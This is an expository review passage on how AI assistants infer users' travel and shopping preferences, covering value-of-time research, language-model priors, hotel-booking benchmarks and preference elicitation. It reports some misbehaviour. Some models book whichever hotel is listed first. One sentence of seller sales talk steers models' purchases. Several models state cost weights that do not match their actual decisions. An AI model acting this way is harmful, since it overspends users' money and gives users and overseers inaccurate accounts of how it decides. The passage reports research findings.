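A more recent method, LISTEN, works from a written description of the user's priorities without asking further questions. Jovine, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested two versions in *LISTEN to Your Preferences*. In the first, a language model reads the description and gives each attribute a weight, and ordinary software uses those weights to score every option and find the best. The model then looks at the winner's full details and adjusts the weights, and the process repeats. The second is a tournament in which the model picks a favourite from each of several random batches and then chooses among the favourites.

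The tests covered two flight searches, with 903 and 216 itineraries, as well as 77 headphones and 4,938 university exam timetables. In each case, the person who wrote the description also ranked the options they liked best. Both versions tended to beat the simpler automatic methods, such as weighting all the numerical attributes equally.

To see where weights could work, Jovine and colleagues generated 10,000 random sets of weights and counted how often the top-scoring option was on the person's list. The rate was 34% for one flight search and only 0.25% for the other, and weights did best where the rate was high. For the headphones, it was 5.5% because the description included a strict budget and required features. When the researchers removed these hard limits, the rate rose to 24% and the version that uses weights did much better. The tournament did about equally well with and without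 them. An assistant that turns a request into weights should therefore extract the hard limits first and use them to filter the options.

The experiments used Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and current models would probably do better. But the descriptions were also ambiguous. When four other people read them and picked an option, many of their top choices were not on the writer's list.

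### What drivers said and what they paid

The main objection to asking is hypothetical bias, a systematic difference between what people choose in a survey and what they choose when the consequences are real. Economists had an unusually good opportunity to measure it on a ten-mile stretch of State Route 91 in Orange County, California, where drivers could use the free lanes or pay for express lanes that were never congested. The toll varied by the hour on a fixed schedule.

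*Uncovering the Distribution of Motorists' Preferences for Travel Time and Reliability* (Small, Winston and Yan, 2005) used surveys from 1999 and 2000. Its data on real choices covered 522 people, 438 from a telephone survey and 84 from a mail survey. About a quarter of them used the express lanes. The paper also drew on 633 answers to hypothetical questions from 81 people, 55 of whom had also reported their real trips.

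Each hypothetical question offered two routes. In an example from the supplement by Small and colleagues, the free lanes usually take 25 minutes, with an unexpected delay of at least ten minutes one day in five. The express lanes take 15 minutes and cost $3.75, with such delays one day in twenty.

To estimate how much time the express lanes saved on the real trips, the researchers collected travel times on the free lanes on eleven days, between 4 and 10 a.m. The typical saving peaked at 5.6 minutes, at around 7:15. They measured unreliability as the difference between the 50th and 80th percentiles of the time saved, that is, between a typical day and a bad one. This difference peaked later in the morning than the typical saving, so they could distinguish a dislike of slow traffic from a dislike of unpredictable traffic.

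Small and colleagues then estimated a single mixed logit from both kinds of choice. In simplified form, it has two equations:

Real choices: U = β(real)x + ε(real)

Hypothetical choices: U = β(stated)x + ε(stated)

The model lets the average coefficients on the toll, travel time and unreliability differ between the equations, so it does not assume that people do what they say. It also lets the spread of ε differ, which gives each source its own scale. That spread was more than twice as large in the telephone survey as in the mail survey, even though both recorded real trips.

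Combining the sources helps only if they have something in common. Small and colleagues assumed that drivers' tastes for time vary by the same amount in both equations, and that the variation in their tastes for reliability, as a proportion of the average, is also the same. They also assumed that sex, age and household size have the same effects in both. When they tried to estimate the unobserved differences between drivers from the real choices alone, the calculation did not converge. When they left those differences out, the results for real choices were nearly the same with and without the survey answers, which suggests that adding the answers had not distorted them.

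| | Real choices | Hypothetical choices |
|---|---|---|
| People | 522 | 81 |
| Choices in the model | 522 | 633 |
| Median value of time, per hour | $21.46 | $11.92 |
| 90% confidence interval | $11.47 to $29.32 | $7.09 to $21.06 |
| Width of the range covering the middle half of drivers | $10.47 | $13.31 |

The value of time estimated from real choices was $21.46 an hour, about 93% of the average wage. The estimate from hypothetical choices was $11.92, little more than half as much. Differences in scale cannot explain the gap, since both figures are ratios of coefficients and scale cancels out. A gap this large could easily change what an assistant buys. Suppose a flight costs $50 more and saves three hours. The time saved is worth about $64 at the higher value, which justifies the extra fare, but only about $36 at the lower one.

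### Why the stated value was lower

Brownstone and Small (2004), in *Valuing Time and Reliability*, compared these results with those from a second toll road, Interstate 15 near San Diego. Arindam Ghosh had estimated that drivers there who already had an electronic toll tag valued their time at a median of $40 an hour based on real choices and $16 based on hypothetical ones. The difference was statistically significant on both roads.

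Brownstone and Small suggest two explanations. One is that drivers may plan to use the free lanes, leave home late, and then pay the toll to arrive on time, but not think of such mornings when filling in a survey. If so, the higher figure partly measures what people pay when they are in a hurry, and an assistant booking a flight weeks ahead should not assume it is the right one.

Alternatively, drivers may overestimate delays. When asked how much time the express lanes would save them, they typically gave about twice the true figure. If a driver remembers a 10-minute delay as 20 minutes, a survey question about a 20-minute delay makes them think of one that really lasts 10. The driver states what they would pay to avoid 10 minutes, the analyst divides it by 20, and the estimated value of time is half the true value. An assistant could reduce this error by asking about a trip the user knows,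 such as "the time you got stuck at Denver", and looking up how long the delay really was.

### The bias can go either way

In most other settings, people overstate what they would pay. *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 57 studies that compared hypothetical choices with real or more realistic ones. Of 18 studies of consumer goods, 11 found strong evidence of bias, while 7 of 10 health studies found little or none. In transport, 12 of 14 found significant bias, and the two exceptions did not involve money.

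Even within transport, the direction of the gap varies. Many studies found that people understate the value of their time. In a laboratory experiment on unexpected waiting, for instance, the stated value was 70% of the real one. But in an Australian study, the stated value of time was about right for car travel and too high for public transport.

One theory is that people find it hard to imagine how unpleasant something will feel. In an experiment by Kang and Camerer, people offered more to avoid eating an unpleasant food when they might really have to eat it than when the question was hypothetical. Drivers who pay to escape a traffic jam are also paying to avoid something unpleasant, which might explain why they understate what they would pay, while shoppers overstate what they would pay for things they want.

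The bias also depends on the question. In a study of beef steaks, people exaggerated how likely they were to buy a steak at all, but not how much more they would pay for a better one. Haghani and colleagues found the same pattern in many other studies, once the analysis allowed for differences in scale. An assistant should therefore get more reliable answers by asking which of two hotels the user prefers than by asking whether they would pay for an upgrade.

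### Narrowing the gap

One remedy is to give the answers real consequences. Researchers sometimes tell participants that one of their choices, picked at random, will be carried out. An experiment of this kind, run before a music streaming service launched, predicted what the same people did five months later better than purely hypothetical questions did. When carrying out a choice is impractical, researchers can instead tell people that their answers will influence a real decision. Haghani and colleagues, in the second part of their review, report mixed results for this approach. It raised what people said they would pay for beef in one study but had no significant effect for renewable energy in another.

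An assistant has an advantage here because it can buy what the user picks. The user's answer to "Which of these should I book?" therefore has consequences, unlike an answer to "Do you generally prefer shorter flights?"

Another common remedy is to warn people that survey respondents tend to overstate what they would pay. This warning often lowers the amounts people state, but an assistant should be careful about copying it, because it would probably make the bias worse for users who already understate the value of their time.

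Researchers can also build questions around a recent real trip. They make the chosen option worse, or improve one the person rejected, and ask whether the person would still make the same choice. Chiu and Guevara tested this on commuters in 2019. Ordinary survey questions gave a value of time that was too low, but the estimate from questions about real trips was statistically indistinguishable from the one based on real choices. The model based on the real-trip questions also predicted other real choices better. However, few studies have tested this method. Haghani and colleagues describe a laboratory experiment, in the first part of the review, in which referring to a real experience lowered the estimated value of time, which would make the usual bias in transport worse.

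An assistant with access to old bookings could easily ask such questions: "In March you paid $260 for a four-hour flight when there was a seven-hour one for $180. Would you still have taken it at $320?" The user only has to imagine a different price. But the analysis needs some care, because a user who chose the March flight for its legroom might accept the higher price for that reason and not to save time.

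The third approach is to combine both kinds of evidence, as Small and colleagues did. Real choices set the overall level of the value of time, and hypothetical choices supply the variation that real ones lack. An assistant is well placed to do this because it can record both what users say and what they later buy.

Multiplying every stated value by a fixed number would be a mistake, though, because it can exaggerate how much users differ from one another. In the toll-lane study, multiplying by 1.8 would bring the stated median up to the real one, but the range covering the middle half of drivers would then be about $24 wide, compared with $10.47 when estimated from real choices. A joint model can adjust the average and the spread separately.

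People's answers were still informative about them as individuals. Drivers who were more inclined to use the express lanes in real life were also more inclined to choose them in the survey. So an assistant can learn something from a new user's answers before it has seen any purchases, but it has to base its correction for the gap between answers and behavior on other users who have made similar trips. A correction based on Californian drivers would have made the estimate worse for the Australian public transport users, who had already overstated the value of their time.

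## The case for relying on a language model's general knowledge

A newly launched assistant has no other users to base a correction on and no record of the traveller's purchases, and the traveller may not want to answer questions about a $180 ticket. Some researchers think the assistant can still make good initial guesses, because its language model was trained on a vast amount of writing about travel, including hotel reviews, complaints about layovers and probably transport economists' papers. The model should be able to guess that a consultant on a business trip will pay more to save three hours than a student on holiday would.

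The untrained models' assumption that people want cheap flights, in Qiu and colleagues' flight experiment, was a successful guess of this kind. Such a guess requires no effort from the user, and later choices can correct it. The case for relying on these guesses depends on how good they are and whether they are really about the user.

### From a stated trade-off to a prior

Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026), in *Agentic-Priors*, use a language model's guess as the starting point for a choice model. They ask the language model for amounts of money rather than logit coefficients, because it has no reference for how large a coefficient should be.

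One prompt describes a woman aged 39 to 54 who commutes in second class, earns between 50,000 and 100,000 Swiss francs a year and pays her own fare. The model returns three numbers. The first is what she would pay to save an hour of travel. The other two are how much more she would pay for an ordinary train, or for a car, than for the Swissmetro, a proposed underground magnetic train, if the time and cost were the same.

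A formula then converts the value of time into a coefficient:

β(hour) = −c × V / s

Here V is the stated value of an hour, and s is the standard deviation of prices across the options. The constant c is the utility lost when the price rises by one standard deviation. Arcanjo and colleagues set c to 1 for every dataset.

Suppose the language model's estimate is that a traveller would pay $30 to save an hour, and flight prices have a standard deviation of $50. Each extra dollar then lowers utility by 1/50 = 0.02, and each extra hour by 30/50 = 0.6. These are the coefficients of the traveller in the first example. The language model supplied only their ratio, $30 an hour. Their scale came from setting c to 1, which is an assumption about how consistently people choose.

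The method centres the prior on the converted numbers. To allow for error, it puts a bell curve around each coefficient, with a standard deviation of 1 when the attributes are measured in standard deviations. In the example, the price coefficient is −1 on this scale, so the prior is wide enough to leave a 16% chance that the traveller prefers to pay more. The method then updates the prior with Bayes' rule as the user makes choices.

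### Tests on seven datasets

Arcanjo and colleagues tested the method on seven public datasets: Swiss travellers choosing between trains and cars, everyday trips in London, new cars in the United States and in China, electric against petrol cars, beer, and credit cards. The London data record real trips, and the rest come from hypothetical choices. They used Qwen3-32B, a fairly small open language model, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. For each dataset, they set aside 100 people and measured how often each method correctly predicted their choices before seeing any of those choices.

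| Dataset | Uninformed prior | Language model, task only | Language model, with user profile | Direct prediction | Model fitted to other people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss travel | 26% | 56% | 63% | 57% | 70% |
| London trips | 22% | 47% | 62% | 44% | 78% |
| Cars, US | 34% | 57% | 52% | 48% | 64% |
| Cars, China | 36% | 45% | 44% | 42% | 50% |
| Electric cars | 49% | 56% | 54% | 49% | 66% |
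| Beer | 35% | 41% | 48% | 48% | 54% |
| Credit cards | 51% | 66% | 63% | 56% | 75% |

The uninformed prior has the same spread but is centred on zero, so it contains no information about which attributes people like. With a user profile, the language model's prior was more accurate on every dataset, by 5 to 40 percentage points. The two largest gains, on the Swiss and London trips, are inflated because the uninformed prior did worse there than random guessing, which would have scored 35% and 25% respectively.

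The same language model also predicted choices directly, without a choice model, by reading the user's profile and giving a probability for each option. These predictions were up to 18 points less accurate than those made with the prior, and never significantly better. On four of the datasets, they fell further behind as more of the user's choices became available, which fits the earlier finding that language models often fail to learn from a series of choices.

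The last column shows what an assistant loses by having no data. A hierarchical Bayes model fitted to hundreds of other people's choices was the most accurate on all seven datasets. To measure the difference, Arcanjo and colleagues fitted such models to smaller and smaller surveys until the language model's prior did equally well. They compared the two by log-loss, which scores the probability given to the option the person chose and penalizes confident mistakes heavily. By that measure, the prior did as well as a model fitted to about 6 people for cars in China, 10 for Swiss travel, 18 for London trips and 38 for beer. By accuracy, it matched a model fitted to about 6 people at most, except for beer.

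A company could survey 40 people in an afternoon, and a large travel site has millions of bookings, so a prior like this is of little use to either unless they are launching something new, such as a night train. The advantage over the uninformed prior also faded quickly. For London trips, electric cars and beer, the advantage in accuracy disappeared after a single observed choice.

The results may slightly overstate how well the method works. All seven datasets are public, and researchers have published values of time from some of them, so the answers may have been in the model's training data. On the other hand, larger models might do better. Of the seven other open models tested on some of the datasets, all of them small, most scored within a few points of Qwen. The exception, Gemma 3 12B, output such large sums of money for the Swiss trips and American cars that its log-loss was worse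 than the uninformed prior's.

### Knowing the task and knowing the person

The second and third columns of percentages differ only in whether the language model saw a description of the user. The description made the predictions slightly worse on four of the seven datasets, and the drop was statistically significant for credit cards. The model mostly contributed knowledge of the task, such as people's dislike of annual fees and long journeys.

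The description helped for Swiss travel, beer and especially London trips, where it raised accuracy by 15 points. The London profiles included whether the person had a driving licence, a car in the household or a pass for free public transport, circumstances that nearly determine how some people travel. The beer profiles recorded how often the person bought beer and what they usually paid. The credit card profiles included only the customer's age, gender and income.

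The profiles themselves are much of the problem. The models fitted to other people's choices gained 7 or 8 points from the same profiles for London trips and beer, but less than 2 points on every other dataset. Age and income do little to help any model predict whether someone minds a long flight. To personalize a first guess, an assistant would probably get more from a fact such as the user having to collect a child at six.

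### Ranges that are far too narrow

Arcanjo and colleagues also asked the language model for a plausible range around each number, hoping to use it as the spread of the prior. On the Swiss data, they had to widen these ranges about 16-fold before the assistant learned as fast as it did with the fixed spread.

Bayes' rule weighs a prior by how certain it is. Suppose the model puts a traveller's value of time at $30 an hour, with a standard deviation of $2, while the traveller's own choices point to $60, with a standard error of $20. If both are bell curves, combining them gives an estimate of $30.30, so the traveller's choices have almost no effect. If the model's standard deviation were $32 instead, the same choices would move the estimate to about $52.

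Before the first choice, the narrow stated ranges predicted slightly better than the fixed spread, because their central guesses were reasonable. But after six choices, log-loss had fallen only from 0.88 to 0.84 with the stated ranges, compared with a drop from 0.85 to 0.62 with the fixed spread.

Asking the model the same question eight times and measuring how much its answers varied did not solve the problem. The model kept giving similar answers, but that consistency does not show how much travellers differ. An assistant that used the model's stated confidence to decide whether to check with the user would therefore check far too rarely.

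### Does a language model value time as people do?

*Agentic-Priors* measures predictions, whereas Yan, Liu and Yin (2025) studied the value of time itself in *Valuing Time in Silicon*. They gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, 13 driving options that an earlier study had shown to people. The options differed in toll, travel time and whether there were trucks on the road. GPT-4o played drivers who differed in income, age, sex, education and reason for travelling, and ranked the options 60 times for each combination. The researchers treated each ranking as a series of logit choices, with the first being the best of 13 options, the second the best of the remaining 12, and so on.

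GPT-4o's average value of time was $7.92 an hour, well within the human study's range of $6.02 to $10.56 after adjusting for inflation. The value was also higher for drivers with higher incomes and lower for leisure trips, as it is for people.

But the model's estimates varied too little between drivers. When the driver's wage rose from $15 to $50 an hour, the estimated value of time rose only from $6.74 to $8.77. It rose less than 0.3% for each 1% of extra income, well below what studies of people find. The estimated value of time was also only 10% to 14% lower for leisure trips than for business trips. An assistant that relied on this model would treat rich and poor travellers too much alike.

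The match with people is also weaker than it looks, because the answer depended on the tolls. Yan and colleagues repeated the exercise with higher tolls and the same travel times. The table applies their regression results to one driver, a woman in her twenties on a business trip who has a degree and earns $25 an hour.

| Average price of an hour saved, across the options | GPT-4o's implied value of an hour |
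|---|---|
| $6.60 | $8 |
| $9.70 | $11 |
| $19.40 | $20 |
| $29.10 | $28 |
| $38.80 | $34 |
| $48.50 | $43 |

The estimated value of time rises almost one for one with the prices offered. Estimates from people also rise when the options get more expensive, so this is partly a human trait. Still, GPT-4o's $7.92 may reflect the old study's low tolls as much as any knowledge of what an hour is worth to a driver.

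General knowledge may also fit some people better than others. In *XChoice*, Qi, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted the same model of how people divide up their day to 4,307 Americans and to five language models playing those people. The fitted weights differed most consistently between the Americans and the language models for Black and for married respondents. Other things equal, Black respondents spent relatively more time on leisure than the comparison group, but three of the language models had them spending relatively less.

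### Whose taste fills the gap?

In the studies above, the language model estimated or imitated a person. Many assistants choose without doing either. Their choices may then reflect the model's own taste, which is the main objection to relying on general knowledge. "Taste" here means only that a choice model with stable weights on price, quality and other attributes fits the language model's decisions.

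In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) told language models that a user relied on them for every decision, but gave no information about the user. The models chose between two hotel rooms 240 times, with prices from 1,600 to 3,200 Hong Kong dollars. The researchers fitted a logit model to the choices and compared the results with those of a 2015 study of guests at a Hong Kong hotel.

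| Willingness to pay, in HK$ | Hotel guests | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view | 771 | 511 | 116 | 264 |
| Access to the hotel club | 437 | 1,874 | 1,349 | 849 |
| Free cancellation | 122 | 1,616 | 712 | 439 |

The guests were willing to pay for the view, while the models' choices put value on the club and the right to cancel. Some of these figures are unreliable because they depend on how the rooms were presented. Swapping the order of the rooms cut Llama's estimated value for the view from 511 to 193 and raised GPT-4o's from 116 to 365. The description of the club was also longer than the others, and shortening it roughly halved the club's estimated value. A hotel could exploit this by writing longer descriptions of whatever it wants to sell.

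### PriceBench

The largest test of this kind, *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026), compared 28 language models from eight providers. Kireyev used 179 real New York hotels to build 3,600 tasks, half with two hotels to choose from and half with three. Each hotel had a price, a star rating, a guest review score and other details, and the price and some of the details changed from task to task. Every model did each task twice, with the hotels in a different order the second time. The only instruction was to book a room for one night.

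For the two-hotel tasks, the logit was:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−D))

D = c + β[ln p(A) − ln p(B)] + γ[x(A) − x(B)]

P(A) is the probability that the model books the first hotel listed. D is that hotel's lead in utility, p is the price, x is the other attributes, and β and γ are their coefficients. The constant c captures any tendency to pick the first hotel regardless of its attributes. Because the formula uses the logarithm of the price, a 10% discount has the same effect on a cheap room as on an expensive one. Kireyev also fitted a version with the price in plain dollars. It fit about half of the models that responded to price at least as well, and it ranked the models almost identically.

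Five models chose the first hotel listed between 88% and 100% of the time, so whoever set the order of the list could largely determine which hotel was booked. All five were small open models, such as Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B, though some equally small models did respond to price and quality.

The others differed greatly in what they wanted. To compare them, Kireyev calculated how much each would pay for one more point on the ten-point review scale when a room is $250 a night. At that price, an extra dollar raises the logarithm of the price by about 1/250, so willingness to pay is 250 times the review coefficient divided by the size of the price coefficient.

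| Language model | Coefficient on log price | Willingness to pay for one review point |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | −5.71 | $68 |
| GPT-5.4 | −7.02 | $107 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −4.75 | $139 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | −4.56 | $222 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | −2.47 | $500 |
| Phi-4 Mini | −0.76 | $1,071 |

GPT-5.4 and Phi-4 Mini have similar review coefficients, about 3.0 and 3.3, but they choose different hotels because GPT-5.4's price coefficient is nine times as large. Given identical two-hotel tasks, GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night and Phi-4 Mini at $393. The same request could therefore cost a user $146 more a night with Phi-4 Mini.

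The results give no sign that this problem disappears as models improve. More capable models chose more consistently, which means that their scale was larger, but their trade-off between price and quality had no significant relationship with capability. That trade-off varied even within one family, since GPT-5.4 Nano valued a review point almost five times as highly as GPT-5.4. Eleven models also preferred all five of the big hotel chains to comparable independent hotels, although location explained part of that. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), which ran randomized experiments in a mock online shop, also found differences between models.

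The dollar amounts call for more caution than the ranking. Published estimates of what people pay for a review point range from $0 to about $61, which is lower than the figure for any model in the table. But those studies used other methods, and nobody has given Kireyev's tasks to people. On a subset of the tasks, letting Phi-4 Mini reason before answering cut its figure from $1,020 to $147. The figure fell for all five models tested this way, so assistants that reason by default may overpay less than the main results suggest.

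Sellers can also influence a model's choices directly. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) added one sentence of sales talk to one of two otherwise matched products, then raised its price until a model chose it only half the time. At equal prices, six combinations of sentence and model seemed equally effective, with the model choosing the promoted product at least 95% of the time. Yet the price increases needed to cancel the effect ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. Some of these sentences, such as a claim of 10,000 customers, carry information that a sensible buyer might use, but the user would still be paying up to a fifth more because of a claim they never saw.

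### Can the user's instructions override it?

An obvious remedy is to tell the model about the user. When Reusens and colleagues tried this, the models' choices shifted in the right direction but often much too far. Told that the user was a student travelling on a budget, Gemini 3.1 Pro took the cheapest room every time, though real students sometimes pay a little extra for a room they can cancel. Told that the user was a business traveller whose company was paying, the same model was willing to pay HK$92,562 for club access, about 29 times the price of the most expensive room, though real companies have policies that limit travel spending. Three past choices of the more expensive room raised the value the models placed on club access 6-fold to 10-fold, depending on the model.

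Describing a client in words can also mislead a model. When Kireyev asked six models to book for a "value-conscious" client, the choices of all six implied a higher willingness to pay for quality, which rose from $70 to $215 for Gemma 2 9B. A client who used that phrase might well have meant the opposite.

Giving the model exact weights should remove the ambiguity. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with medical diagnoses, where the trade-off is between missing an illness, diagnosing one that isn't there, and putting off the decision. The researchers, from Carnegie Mellon and Microsoft Research, asked four model configurations how likely the illness was and what they would decide. The researchers then fitted a logit to find the relative weights on those three outcomes that best explained the decisions, and separately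 asked the models to state those weights.

| Model | Decisions that match its stated costs | Decisions that match the fitted costs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 82% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 75% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 73% |

The fitted costs have an advantage because they are estimated from the same decisions they explain. Even so, the models' stated priorities were poor guides to their decisions. When the prompt gave exact costs, the decisions usually shifted towards them, but some shifted too little and others too far. With GPT-5, the implied costs moved in the wrong direction in an eighth of cases with high reasoning and a quarter with minimal reasoning.

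Diagnosing patients is very different from booking flights, but the same failure would be easy to miss in a travel assistant. A user could ask how it weighs time against money, be told "$30 an hour", and get bookings that imply $60. The design in *Agentic-Priors* avoids this mismatch because the language model only provides the trade-off, and ordinary software applies it. The $30 may still be wrong for that user, but the user can see and change it before the assistant buys anything.

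## The case for showing options, because preferences form on seeing them

A user who sees "$30 an hour" can correct it only if they have a better figure in mind. Supporters of the first three views assume that such a figure exists, but disagree about where to look for it. Supporters of the fourth view want the assistant to show options because they think people often have no figure in mind until they see the options.

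The idea comes from psychology. *Constructive Consumer Choice Processes* (Bettman, Luce and Payne, 1998) argues that people can only process so much information, so consumers often lack well-defined preferences and construct them with whatever strategy suits the task. If so, the way someone asks about a preference should affect the answer.

### Two bets in a Las Vegas casino

The psychologist Paul Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference* (1995), reviews experiments in which it did. In one of them, he and Sarah Lichtenstein offered people on the floor of the Four Queens Casino pairs of bets like this one, with chips worth 25 cents:

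| Bet | Chance of winning | Chance of losing |
|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 11 in 12, wins 12 chips | 1 in 12, loses 24 chips |
| Long shot | 2 in 12, wins 79 chips | 10 in 12, loses 5 chips |

Both bets win 9 chips on average. When people had to choose one, about half took each. They then named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, and about 88% asked more for the long shot. Among those who had chosen the safe bet, 87% asked more for the long shot, the bet they had turned down.

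The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit this finding. They listed 13 possible flaws, including that the experimenters were psychologists, and ran an experiment designed to rule them out, but the reversals persisted.

Slovic argues that naming a price draws attention to amounts of money, so people start from the 79 chips and adjust too little for the poor odds. In a later study with non-cash prizes such as a dinner for two, reversals fell from 41% to 24%.

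The effect also occurs without gambling. When people chose between two highway safety programs, 67% picked the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other people saw the same programs with one number missing and filled in the value that would make the two equally attractive. Their answers implied that only 4% would choose the program that saved more lives. The most important attribute seems to count for more when people choose between options than when they fill in a missing number.

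This is a problem for a model with fixed coefficients. A change of scale could not reverse which option people prefer, so the ratio between the coefficients must have changed. Suppose a traveller is asked what fare would make the four-hour flight as good as the seven-hour one at $180, and answers $240. That implies $20 an hour, so the traveller should refuse flight B at $260. Shown both flights, the same traveller might still take B, because speed matters most to them and they give it extra weight when choosing.

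Showing users options is another way of asking what they prefer, and it influences the answer in its own way. The experiments do not establish that the choice is right and the number wrong. The practical case for showing options depends on whether it leads to plans that users like better.

### From a request to a specification

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?*, tested this in travel and shopping. A planning assistant typically turns a request into a list of conditions, called a specification, and a planner then searches for a plan that meets them all. Some conditions are fixed, such as the destination and dates. Others are preferences stated as if they were rules. A traveller who asks for restaurants rated at least 3.8 might happily accept a slightly lower rating for less than half the price, but the planner excludes any restaurant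 below 3.8.

In the ReSHAPE task, the assistant revises the specification before planning starts. It can loosen or tighten conditions, or write a trade-off, such as lowering the minimum restaurant rating from 3.8 to 3.3 only for plans where the average meal costs less than $30.

To score a revision, the researchers had to know every plan the user would accept, which no real person could tell them. They therefore simulated the users. Each has six preferences about things like meal cost and hotel rating, and judges a whole plan by its utility:

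U(plan) = weighted average of how far each attribute beats the user's expectations − penalty for going over budget

A high-importance attribute has three times the weight of a low-importance one. The attributes are added up, so cheap meals can make up for a mediocre rating. Going 10% over budget barely lowers the utility, while spending twice the budget lowers it by a full point, which is large given that the first term of the utility ranges from −1 to 1. The user accepts any plan whose utility is at most 0.05 below that of the best plan the original request allows, unless it violates a deal-breaker. The deal-breaker is a hard limit, but it looks like any other preference in the request.

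The assistant can ask questions and show plans up to ten times in total. A language model puts the simulated user's reactions into words without revealing any numbers. The researchers built 88 trip-planning tasks and 87 shopping tasks from existing benchmarks, and added to each a trade-off that the request ruled out but the user would accept.

### Scoring the specification

One trip is a three-day visit to Savannah for two people on a budget of $1,400. The user asks for lodging rated at least 3.0, which is the deal-breaker, and for restaurants that list at most two cuisines on average. But this user cares little about the number of cuisines and a lot about the cost of meals, which isn't mentioned in the request. Only three of the 23 restaurants list two cuisines or fewer, and two of those charge more than $100 a meal for the couple.

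Zhang and colleagues score a specification by its recall, the share of acceptable plans that it admits, and its precision, the share of admitted plans that are acceptable. Each plan counts in proportion to how far its utility is from the acceptance threshold, so borderline plans have little effect on the scores. F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, which is low if either is low. The table gives all three on a scale of 0 to 100.

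| Specification for the Savannah trip | Plans admitted | Share acceptable | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No conditions | 7,402,780 | 0.7% | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Original request | 20 | 35% | 58 | 0 | 0 |
| Request plus the planted trade-off | 2,680 | 81% | 95 | 7 | 13 |
| After asking ten questions | 20 | 35% | 58 | 0 | 0 |
| After showing ten plans | 47,420 | 41% | 33 | 46 | 38 |

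The assistant that asked questions correctly learned that the user preferred places with fewer cuisines. It did not learn that cheap meals would make up for more cuisines, and it left the request unchanged. The assistant that showed plans did not learn this either, but it found that the user would accept three cuisines and, later, a higher total price. Loosening those two conditions was enough for the planner to find an acceptable plan, at $1,514.

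To check the simulation against people, Zhang and colleagues recruited 20 students, who each judged six trips on behalf of a described traveller. For each trip, the students chose between a plan that met the original request and one that required revising it. Half the revisions were the planted trade-offs, and half were decoys that offered something the traveller did not care about in return for the sacrifice. The students chose the plan that required a revision 70% of the time with the planted trade-offs and 18% of the time with the decoys.

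Most students agreed with the simulated user in 11 of the 12 scenarios, and they split evenly in the other. Individual students agreed with it 76% of the time, and they disagreed with each other so much that no single set of answers could have matched theirs more often. This suggests that the simulated user weighs attributes much as people do. But the students were shown the traveller's priorities, so the check doesn't tell us how people discover their own.

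### Showing plans against asking questions

In travel, adding the one planted trade-off raised the share of trips that ended in an acceptable plan from 12% to 55% with Gemini 3.6 Flash as the planner, and from 14% to 47% with GPT-6 Luna. The gains in shopping were proportionally smaller, from 26% to 38% with Gemini and from 22% to 57% with Luna. Ignoring the user's stated preferences altogether did worst, with 8% to 11% acceptable.

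The assistants rarely found such trade-offs. Zhang and colleagues tested 14 combinations of language model and agent software on the trips, and none admitted more than 32% of the acceptable plans, compared with 54% for the request plus the planted trade-off. In shopping, the best of eight combinations admitted 13%, compared with 53% for the request plus the trade-off. On the trips, about three quarters of the assistants' actions were asking questions or checking plans by themselves, and only a tenth were showing the user a plan.

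A better model might both show more plans and write better specifications, so the researchers also ran Gemini 3.6 Flash under four fixed strategies. The scores are averages over the 88 trips.

| Strategy | Precision | Recall | F1 | Acceptable plan found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the original request | 12.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 12% |
| Ask about preferences | 14.7 | 9.6 | 5.3 | 22% |
| Revise without the user | 6.9 | 22.9 | 3.5 | 19% |
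| Show one excluded plan at a time | 14.2 | 43.6 | 15.0 | 35% |
| Show pairs to test a trade-off | 14.6 | 28.6 | 12.3 | 26% |
| Add the planted trade-off | 26.5 | 53.8 | 21.5 | 55% |

Showing single plans scored 9.7 F1 points higher than asking questions, and 11.2 points higher when Claude Sonnet 4.6 replaced Gemini. Most of the benefit came from the first four units of feedback. After that, recall kept rising but the planner did no better, because it needs only one good plan and the specification also allowed more bad ones. Showing pairs of plans was more precise when the assistant guessed the right kind of trade-off, but it ended up with a meaningful trade-off on only 28 of the 88 trips.

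However, the comparison puts asking at a disadvantage, because the assistant could ask only which direction the user preferred on one attribute, or how important that attribute was. The rules barred questions about trade-offs, such as "Would you accept a lower rating if the meals cost half as much?" Stated choice experiments use questions of this sort, and a user who accepts or rejects a displayed plan is answering a very similar one. The comparison is therefore better evidence for asking about concrete options than against asking in general.

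Showing plans also didn't beat Gemini's ordinary behaviour on the measure that matters most to a user, how often the planner reaches an acceptable plan. The planner reached one on 35% of trips with single plans shown, and on 31% to 36% when Gemini chose its own mix of questions, checks and displayed plans.

### Users who don't know enough to answer

A well-worded trade-off question can still fail if the user does not know what the attribute is. A first-time hiker cannot say how deep the tread on a boot should be. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) models such people with a method called CoPref, which sorts features into three categories taken from economics. People can state a preference about a search feature, such as price, when asked. For an experience feature, such as the look of a neckline, they need to see examples. For a credence feature, such as one fabric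 over another, they need an explanation.

Saracay and colleagues tested this with 25 people shopping for an imaginary sweater. For each of ten features, participants could answer a question directly, or ask for examples or an explanation. All of them asked for help at least once. They stated a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after an explanation. This is a low bar, since anything they typed counted as a preference, but it suggests that a question alone is often not enough. Participants also differed in which features they needed help with.

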